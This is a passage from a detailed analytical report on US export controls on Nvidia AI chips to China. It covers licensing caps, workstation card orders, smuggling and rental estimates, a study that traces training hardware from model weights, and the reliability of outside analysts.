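Aggregate TPP would matter only if BIS let an exporter pool different products. A company that had sold a million fast chips in the United States could then send China either half a million of them or a million chips half as fast. But the text compares shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", which seems to rule out pooling.

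The 3.4 million chips that companies requested would require US shipments of 6.8 million. If Saif Khan's estimate of about two million chips for China was right, the government would have broken its own cap by approving all the applications, and the total requested is a poor guide to how many chips China could legally receive.

BIS wrote that it wanted to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The cap does very little to achieve this, because it only compares H200s exported to that country with H200s supplied to American customers. It leaves out workstation cards that need no licence, Chinese chips, smuggled chips and rented ones. It is also cumulative, so the allowance never shrinks, even after American customers switch to chips several times as fast.

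### Three million workstation cards

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s. If the card's TPP is close to 4,750, as seems likely, the orders come to

3,000,000 × 4,750 ÷ 15,824 = about 900,000 H100-equivalents

On paper, a card that probably needs no licence would give China as much peak compute as all the licensed H200s.

A Reuters source quoted in The Indian Express said Nvidia could produce at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027, while orders from China had already passed six million. Stockton puts the orders at $70 billion and the price at $11,000 a card, which works out to about 6.4 million cards. Bloomberg expected 1% of the orders, or about 64,000 cards, to arrive over the next few months.

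| Cards | What the number describes | H100-equivalents at TPP 4,750 | H100-equivalents at TPP 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Highest reported total of Chinese orders | 3.0 million | 1.5 million |
| 6 million | Chinese orders according to Reuters | 1.8 million | 910,000 |
| 3 million | Orders from the three largest buyers | 900,000 | 455,000 |
| 700,000 | Deliveries Bloomberg expected by the end of 2027 | 210,000 | 106,000 |
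| 64,000 | Deliveries over the next few months | 19,000 | 10,000 |

The right-hand column is included because nobody has confirmed the card's TPP. That uncertainty changes the estimate by a factor of two, while counting orders instead of early deliveries changes it by a factor of 50 or more.

The Bloomberg and Reuters forecasts are closer than they seem, because 700,000 cards would be 11% of the orders and Reuters reported 5% to 10%.

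Three million cards at 600 watts each would draw 1.8 gigawatts, before counting servers and cooling. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.9 gigawatts and estimates that this ran 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese buyers would get about half as much peak compute as OpenAI from nearly the same power.

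The last step is to adjust for the share of peak performance that the cards achieve. Without NVLink, they would spend more of a large training run waiting for data from each other. No one appears to have published a figure for a big cluster of them. If, for example, H100s reach 35% of their peak in training and these cards reach 20%, the 700,000 cards expected by the end of 2027 would do the work of 120,000 H100s, rather than the 210,000 implied by peak performance. The loss would be smaller when running trained models that fit on one card or a few, because each group can handle requests independently.

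### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are often full-performance products that Nvidia built for other markets. Testing the compliant version doesn't show how many smuggled chips are in China.

Investigators working from documents can confirm only small quantities of restricted chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a report by C4ADS, an American non-profit, which traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million to Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS also found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that had travelled through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. It counted only chips explicitly named in the records, so these figures are very low minimums.

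Press investigations allege much more. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, The Information reported that a network of companies had helped move about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this. US prosecutors have separately charged the owner of one computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers using false documents about their end users.

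Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also compares Chinese and Malaysian customs statistics. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by The Information's figures. Trade statistics can differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third country, so the gap is only suggestive.

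Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, but Epoch AI assumes that a lot of smuggling goes undetected.

Fernholz and Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, attribute a different number to Epoch AI, about two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Two million chips could equal 660,000 H100-equivalents if they averaged a third of an H100's peak performance, as an A100 does. But Epoch AI's figures imply that China's total compute is about two million H100-equivalents, so someone more likely mistook that total for the smuggled part.

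Mahadik also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. At OpenAI's ratio of compute to power, that would be around 1.3 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. Fernholz cites Epoch AI data showing that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, though not all of them serve Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal reported that one project there involves about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance. If they are B300s, they equal 82,000 H100s in 16-bit performance, or 127,000 at the B300's highest TPP. That project alone would then give ByteDance more peak compute than all Chinese buyers combined will get from the first 64,000 RTX Pro 5500s.

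Until the November rental rule, using such a data centre was generally legal. An analyst who counted every chip that entered China, legally or not, would still miss its chips.

### Estimates of China's total

Epoch AI's smuggling report allows a rough calculation of the compute inside China. The 300,000 documented H100-equivalents would equal about a quarter of what China had acquired through legal imports and domestic production, so those two sources supplied roughly 1.2 million. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to about 1.9 million, of which about a third was smuggled, as Epoch AI states. Under the report's low and high estimates, the smuggled share ranges from a fifth to well over half.

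ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented chips and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly from domestic chips and foreign cloud services.

| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Smuggled chips through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Calculated from Epoch AI's figures | All chips in China, end of 2025 | 1.9 million | 1.5 to 2.8 million |
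| ChinaTalk | Chips in China plus rented chips abroad | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The second range is too narrow because it accounts for uncertainty only in the number of smuggled chips, not in the other 1.2 million. The totals in the last two rows would agree if Chinese companies rented about 900,000 H100-equivalents abroad, but the methods differ too much to conclude that they did. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers have produced 20 million H100-equivalents. China would have access to about 14% of that total, with a range of 9% to 24%.

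Converting domestic chips into Nvidia equivalents is a further problem because the rate depends on the chip model and the precision. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calculates that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs equal 5,000 to 5,500 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about three to one. For Huawei's newer 950 series, the rate is between 4.5 and 5.1 to one. Applying the 910C rate to the 950 series would overstate its compute by at least 40%.

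ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* instead estimates the country's total compute from how much AI people in China use. The result depends most on utilisation, the share of installed compute in use at any moment, which it assumes is 20%, with a range of 10% to 30%. Changing that assumption by one percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, more than the first year or so of RTX Pro 5500 deliveries might add if the card's TPP is only 2,400. If the total is demand divided by utilisation, raising utilisation from 10% to 30% would cut it by two-thirds.

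Measuring use directly would remove much of this guesswork. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 already has internal counters for the operations it performs. But these are debugging tools that firmware can access, so an owner might tamper with them. Secure meters would take chipmakers an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Ansari adds that the export controls provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries or stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips.

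### Reading the chip from the finished model

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, an independent non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, found a way to get evidence about hardware from AI models. Its report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, relies only on weights that Chinese developers have published.

Before training a model, developers fill its weights with numbers that look random. An algorithm called Philox generates them from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers.

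The chip affects where those numbers go. It splits the job among its processor blocks, each of which runs up to 2,048 threads, or small parallel tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* gives the number of blocks as 132 for Nvidia's Hopper chips, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. That allows up to 270,336, 303,104 and 311,296 threads, respectively. A large table of weights has more entries than this, so each thread fills several. The total number of threads determines which entries each thread fills, so the same seed produces different arrangements on chips with different thread counts.

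Training then changes the weights only partly. The group regenerated the starting values for about six trillion combinations of seed and layout and looked for any that still resembled the published weights. With so many attempts, the group expected the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. (The largest of six trillion independent draws from a normal distribution should be a little over 7, so 8 is slightly cautious.) The strongest matches for the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

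Results like these cannot be due to luck. *SeedPrints*, a separate study, also uses biases from a model's random starting values as a lasting identifier, which makes it more plausible that such traces survive training.

Unemployment Labs tested its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was correct for all 24. It matched one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, to the 152-block GB200, which Nvidia had named as the chip for part of the model's training. The 24 correct answers alone are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, so the sigma values are stronger evidence against chance. The 24 models are more useful for ruling out a systematic mistake, such as software that makes one chip look like another.

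The group also repeated two matches on real chips. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that a B300 reproduced 445 complete rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights bit for bit, and that an H100 did not. A rented GB200 reproduced starting values from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

| Model | Developer | Released | Matching chip | Estimated number of chips | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
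| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
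| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Same seed as K3 | – |

Earlier models from all four companies match Hopper chips. Most of the weights in Kimi K2.7-Code, a Moonshot model from shortly before K3, also match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. The newest models that the group could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on other kinds of AI chips, and the group found no Nvidia pattern in it.

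Developers rarely disclose what hardware they used to train their models. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found few such disclosures.

### What the fingerprint cannot distinguish

The main drawback for auditing compliance-designed chips is that the H800, the H200 and the server version of the H100 all leave the same mark in a model's weights, because they have the same number of processor blocks. This mark therefore can't distinguish a model that started on legally bought H800s from one that started on smuggled H100s or licensed H200s. DeepSeek and Moonshot say they used H800s for their earlier models, and the weights are consistent with that but don't prove it.

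The same problem would probably affect Nvidia's newer cards. The RTX 5090, the Chinese RTX 5090D and the RTX Pro 5500 all have 170 active blocks, so the method should not be able to tell them apart. The H20 might be easier to recognise, since Nvidia seems to have switched off some of its blocks.

AMD chips are the only alternative explanation Unemployment Labs has found for the Blackwell matches. Tom's Hardware explains that someone could configure a chip like AMD's MI300X to appear as two groups of 148 or 152 blocks, though there would be little reason to. The exact values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash rule out this explanation for that model, and Unemployment Labs considers it very unlikely for the other five.

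A match identifies the hardware that produced the starting values, but training could have continued on other hardware, as Barik also notes in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*. It would be odd for a developer to set up a model on Blackwell chips and then move it to slower ones, so it is reasonable to infer that the model was also trained on Blackwell. The weights don't show where the chips were, and renting such chips abroad was not in itself illegal at the time.

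The chip counts in the table are much weaker evidence than the matches. The group estimated each model's total training operations as six times its active parameters times the number of tokens, then assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their peak, in most cases for two to three months. The method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. But the group evidently changed its estimates between versions. Barik and Fakti.bg give a total of around 12,000 chips for the five training runs, while the best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the researchers are not confident in the counts.

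Even if these estimates are right, they are little help in estimating China's total compute. At 16-bit precision, 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwell chips have the computing power of 15,000 to 21,000 H100s, or about 1% of the compute that Epoch AI's figures imply for China. The study is good evidence that four developers had access to Blackwell chips, but a few thousand chips would have been enough to produce these models.

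US officials had made similar accusations without publishing technical evidence. Before V4's release, Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reported a senior official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring GB300 servers and also using GB300s in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, also describes purchases and rentals. The fingerprint that Unemployment Labs later found in K3 is consistent with the GB300 claim, but it can't show whether Moonshot bought or rented the chips.

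The Vanguard found no comment on the study from any of the companies in the sources it reviewed. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had responded to questions about Kratsios's accusation. Nvidia had earlier called reports of chip smuggling "far-fetched", according to Mahadik.

The official who accused DeepSeek also expected the company to remove technical signs of the chips it had used, but this one remained. Now that the method is public, a developer could generate a model's starting values on an older chip and then train the model on Blackwell. The published weights would point to the older chip.

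## How far the outside analysts can be relied on

SemiAnalysis published the first detailed account of the H20 on 9 November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the limits that the chip meets. Nvidia had not yet issued a data sheet, and the free part of the article did not mention Patel's source in Taiwan. Fierce Sensors could not reach officials at the Commerce Department for its article *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs*, so it relied on Patel's strong reputation for accuracy.

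Nobody outside the supply chain could check the figures at the time, but most can be tested now that companies have used the H20 for years.

### How the H20 figures held up

The table compares the figures that circulated in November 2023 with later evidence.

| Reported in November 2023 | Later evidence | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 96 GB of memory | A 2024 benchmark entry lists 96 GB | Yes |
| 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth | Tests on real H20s reached 81% of it | Probably |
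| 296 TFLOPS at 8 bits | Tests on real H20s reached 89% of it | Probably |
| 44 TFLOPS at 32 bits, ordinary units | The number of processor blocks suggests about 40 | Doubtful |
| 900 GB/s over NVLink | No independent measurement | Unconfirmed |
| Over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models | About right for small batches, wrong for large ones | Partly |
| Mass production by December 2023 | The H20 slipped into 2024 | Not for the H20 |

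The doubt about the 32-bit speed comes from a test result that appeared in 2024. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, found an H20 with 78 processor blocks in the results of Geekbench 6, a general-purpose benchmark. The server version of the H100 has 132 blocks and a 32-bit speed of 67 TFLOPS. At the same clock speed, 78 blocks would reach

67 × 78 ÷ 132 = 39.6 TFLOPS

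instead of 44. Nvidia may run the H20 at a clock speed 11% higher than the H100's, or it may have planned a chip with about 87 blocks and then sold one with fewer.

The leaked figure that matters for export law, 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits, fits the block count much better. The 78 blocks would reach 584 TFLOPS with their matrix units at full speed, and a quarter of that is 146. Nvidia therefore seems to have slowed the matrix units in each remaining block to a quarter of their normal rate.

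SemiAnalysis was least accurate about timing. It expected all three chips to enter mass production within a month. Reuters soon reported that the H20 would be late but the L20 and L2 would not, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* then put the H20's mass production several months after SemiAnalysis's date. The original schedule may well have been Nvidia's real plan. But SemiAnalysis's article also raised its forecast of Nvidia's sales volumes because of the new chips, so the mistake affected a forecast that investors were paying for.

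This is a good result for an anonymous leak, but it doesn't establish SemiAnalysis's error rate. People still discuss the H20 article partly because it turned out to be right. Measuring the firm's reliability would require collecting all its leaks, including the forgotten ones.

### Who pays the analysts

SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions, and The Decoder's *Nvidia develops three new AI chips for China* quotes a note the firm sent to clients about the H20. The article's subtitle advertised forecasts of revenue and earnings per share alongside the chip specifications. Customers like these pay for early and surprising news, which encourages a headline like "H20 Faster Than H100" with no mention of batch size. They also lose money when the numbers are wrong, so the firm has a strong reason to get them right, but much less reason to explain its methods to people who don't pay.

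Industry analysts such as Moorhead usually work for firms that sell research and advice to technology companies, so they may be too kind to current or potential clients. Moorhead's defence of Nvidia could be sincere and correct even if Nvidia were a client, but a reader should check. Industry analysts also talk a lot, often without notes. In a discussion published as Futurum's *Rumored NVIDIA B20 For China*, Moorhead said the State Department had set the limits on performance and density, but it was the Commerce Department.

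Think tanks depend mostly on donors and want to change policy, which gives them a reason to use the most alarming version of a number. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, the Institute for Progress (IFP) described the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at running models, without limiting the claim to small batches. Haste is another problem. IFP published *The H20 Problem* while Chinese companies were waiting for $16 billion worth of chips, and IFP gives DeepSeek-V3's training time as four months in one place and less than two in another. DeepSeek reported the shorter time.

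University researchers have less to gain from a particular answer. Gupta and colleagues list support from the National Science Foundation, the US Department of Defense, the Ford Foundation, the Founders Pledge Fund and an industrial programme at Berkeley, and these funders are unlikely to have all wanted the same conclusion. Academics are more likely to make mistakes when they use a number from outside their own work. News sites depend on advertising and subscriptions and have to publish quickly, which helps explain the arithmetic mistakes in their coverage of the H20.

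### Many reports, few sources

An analyst who is independent of Nvidia may still have no evidence except Nvidia's. McGuire used the two companies' roadmaps to forecast that Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027. David Feith repeated the figure in a 2026 piece for the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, but his agreement adds no evidence about the chips. If Huawei's roadmap is too modest or too ambitious, both analysts will be wrong.

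McGuire also cites a DeepSeek test in which Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60% of the H100's performance. IFP and Somala's *Ban the H20*, a guest post for ChinaTalk, cite the same result. Both specify that DeepSeek was running finished models, but McGuire uses the result to support a claim about training. McGuire later says that the H100 is 60% better than the 910C, but the correct figure is 67%, since 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67.

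Most outlets that printed the H20's specifications in late 2023 were reprinting one leaked table, so the volume of coverage made the specifications seem better confirmed than they were. At most three reports were original. SemiAnalysis relied on its contact in Taiwan, the Financial Times on leaked documents and four people, and the Chinese outlet Star Market Daily on an unnamed insider. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rumored to Downgrade AI Chips for China Amid U.S. Restrictions* (2023) took its version from Star Market Daily by way of a Taiwanese news site. All three original reports could trace back to the same Nvidia document, which would be good evidence of what Nvidia planned to sell but not of whether the chip performed as planned.

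Two cited sources can also rest on a single estimate. IFP cites both Somala and SemiAnalysis for its figure of at least a million H20s produced in 2024, but Somala had taken the estimate from SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's accounts are a better check. They show $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, or about 380,000 chips at roughly $12,000 each. Although that quarter included a rush of orders, the sales make a million chips in a year quite believable.

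The claim that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance has an even weaker origin. Gupta and colleagues cite Mujtaba's article, which compares scores from Geekbench's OpenCL test:

| Chip | Processor blocks | Geekbench score | H20's score as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 78 | 248,992 | – |
| H100, smaller version | 114 | 281,868 | 88% |
| H100, server version | 132 | 352,212 | 71% |

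Mujtaba warned that the 28% figure was a single synthetic result that only hinted at the H20's performance. The test also did not measure AI performance. Others repeated the figure without the warning. *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the H20 has "28 percent less processing power than the H100". The H20 has 85% less processing power than the H100 for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use.

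Some sources are impossible to trace. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank report that IFP cites several times, claims to include "new and previously private information" about Huawei. The information may be valuable, but outsiders can't tell whether it overlaps with what other analysts heard.

### Complying and circumventing

In response to the accusation that Nvidia was trying to "skirt" the rules, Moorhead wrote that "the downside for Nvidia would be immense," according to Tom's Hardware. This is a good reason to think that Nvidia obeyed the law, but SemiAnalysis had not accused it of breaking the law. Patel and colleagues were surprised that the government had left a loophole and that Nvidia had found it so quickly.

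Analysts can tell from the specifications that the H20 met the published chip limits, but not whether the limits achieved their purpose, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had more than one. In the 2023 rule, BIS wanted to control chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", and it promised to keep the controls focused so that they would not impair civil trade. The H20 was a fairly good outcome for the government by the first standard, since it is slow at training, and a success by the second, since Nvidia could keep selling. But BIS also worried about China deploying AI models, and the limits worked badly for that purpose because they ignored memory.

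A score just under a limit shows that the manufacturer knew where the limit was, but not that the government would have objected to the product. BIS had even created a class just below the main limit in which exporters had to give notice, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below that as well. When a commenter argued that companies' compliance programmes made more controls unnecessary, BIS replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", which leaves BIS to fix any rules that don't achieve their purpose.

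Nvidia's public replies were limited to compliance with the written rules. In *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China*, Zhiye Liu reported Nvidia's answer that the A800 and H800 were "fully compliant with export control regulations". In October 2023, Nvidia also promised to keep following the rules while supplying products for thousands of applications.

Whether an export is legal can depend on more than the chip's specifications. Exporters need a licence to supply H20s for a Chinese supercomputer, which BIS defines as a system with at least 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. IFP calculated that reaching 200 petaflops takes about 2,700 H20s. It argued that Tencent had probably exceeded that threshold, because training Hunyuan-Large on fewer chips would have taken four to nine months.

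That argument depends on which 32-bit speed one uses. IFP used 74 TFLOPS, the speed of the matrix units in a format that stores each number in 32 bits but multiplies with fewer. Using the ordinary 32-bit speed, 44 TFLOPS, raises the limit to about 4,500 chips and cuts the training time to between two and five months. The definition does not mention matrix formats, so IFP's reading may be right. But under the other reading, Tencent could plausibly have trained its model without breaking the rule.

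### Did the analysts change the rules?

BIS used outside information when it tightened the limits in October 2023. It wrote that the problems had "come to light through open-source reporting, public comments, and the intelligence community", but didn't name any analyst or publication. Officials had probably seen the press reports on the A800, which were eleven months old by then, but the rule doesn't show how much those reports mattered.

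The best-documented outside influence was on the formula. After complaints about the 2022 calculation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the definition of TPP with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, one of the groups it uses to consult industry. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) also lists public comments among the reasons for dropping the interconnect test, along with recent technology and the agency's own analysis.

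Official explanations need checking too. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the new density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. Both chips score above 4,800 TPP, so removing the interconnect test was enough to capture them, whatever their density. In its answers to comments, BIS said it had kept the transfer-rate limit in entry 3A090, but the new text of the entry contains no such limit.

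In 2025 the timing makes the think tanks look more influential than the evidence can support:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Gupta and colleagues describe the H20 as a likely next target, partly because of its memory |
| 7 March 2025 | Somala calls for a ban on the H20 because of its value for running models |
| 15 March | Institute for Progress (2025) proposes a memory bandwidth limit in a submission to the government |
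| 9 April | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence |
| About 15 April | IFP publishes *The H20 Problem*, and Nvidia discloses the requirement shortly afterwards |

IFP's submission reached the government 25 days before the letter, and both treated memory bandwidth as a reason for control. This is the strongest evidence that IFP influenced the letter, but it isn't very strong, because press reports had described officials discussing curbs on the H20 before IFP wrote, and IFP mentioned reports that a regulation might already be ready. The letter also differed from IFP's proposal, which was to control data-centre chips with more than 2 terabytes per second of high-bandwidth memory. The letter covered interconnect bandwidth as well, and press reports put its memory limit at 1.4 terabytes per second.

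IFP published *The H20 Problem* about six days after the letter, so the paper can't have prompted it. In the paper, IFP urged BIS to send Nvidia the kind of letter Nvidia had already received. The editor's note presented the letter as finding a violation of the supercomputer restrictions, but Nvidia mentioned only a "risk" in its filing that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. The government evidently shared IFP's concern.

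The administration later went against the same analysts' advice. In July 2025 it signaled that it might allow H20 sales, a move Fortune linked to a truce in its trade war with China. IFP also argued against selling the H200, but the administration approved sales that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security included memory bandwidth in its January 2026 rule, as IFP had wanted, but set the limit high enough to allow H200 sales.

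### The case that chasing specifications is futile

Gupta and colleagues think that each time the government sets a threshold, manufacturers build chips slightly below it, and Chinese developers use better software to get good models out of those chips. They expect this to continue because selling to China is so lucrative. China's market for gaming hardware alone was worth about $33 billion in 2023. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch every useful chip would be very expensive for American companies, and China would still have smuggled chips, stockpiles and its own manufacturers.

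They also give an example of buyers removing a limit. Nvidia's driver stops RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly with each other, a feature the company reserves for data-centre products. In 2024 a start-up called Tiny Corp released a modified driver that restored it. The case shows that a software restriction may last only until someone removes it. It doesn't show that anyone can undo the cuts to the H20, because Nvidia had not imposed this limit to meet export rules.

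The history of these chips supports the first half of the argument. Nvidia has released a new product after each new limit, usually within months. But while the H800 matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic, the H20 had only 15% of it, so the second round of limits reduced the performance available to Chinese buyers far more than the first.

Somala looks at much the same evidence and wants tighter controls. Somala argues that export controls need one or two years to take full effect, and that DeepSeek's success shows the government set its first limits badly and corrected them late. IFP quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company's problem was never money but the embargo on high-end chips.

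The disagreement is partly about what "futile" means. Tencent's success with H20s shows that the controls did not stop a Chinese company from training a strong model, but they may still have raised its costs. Gupta and colleagues are more careful in their text than in their title, concluding that the controls are "less effective than Washington might like".

They would rather have the government identify the most dangerous uses of AI, set benchmarks for them and train models on deliberately limited hardware to estimate what Chinese developers can do. The idea is sensible, but it would depend on measuring the chips properly. An official who used their figure for the H20, three-quarters of an H100, would give each simulated chip five times the matrix speed of a real H20.
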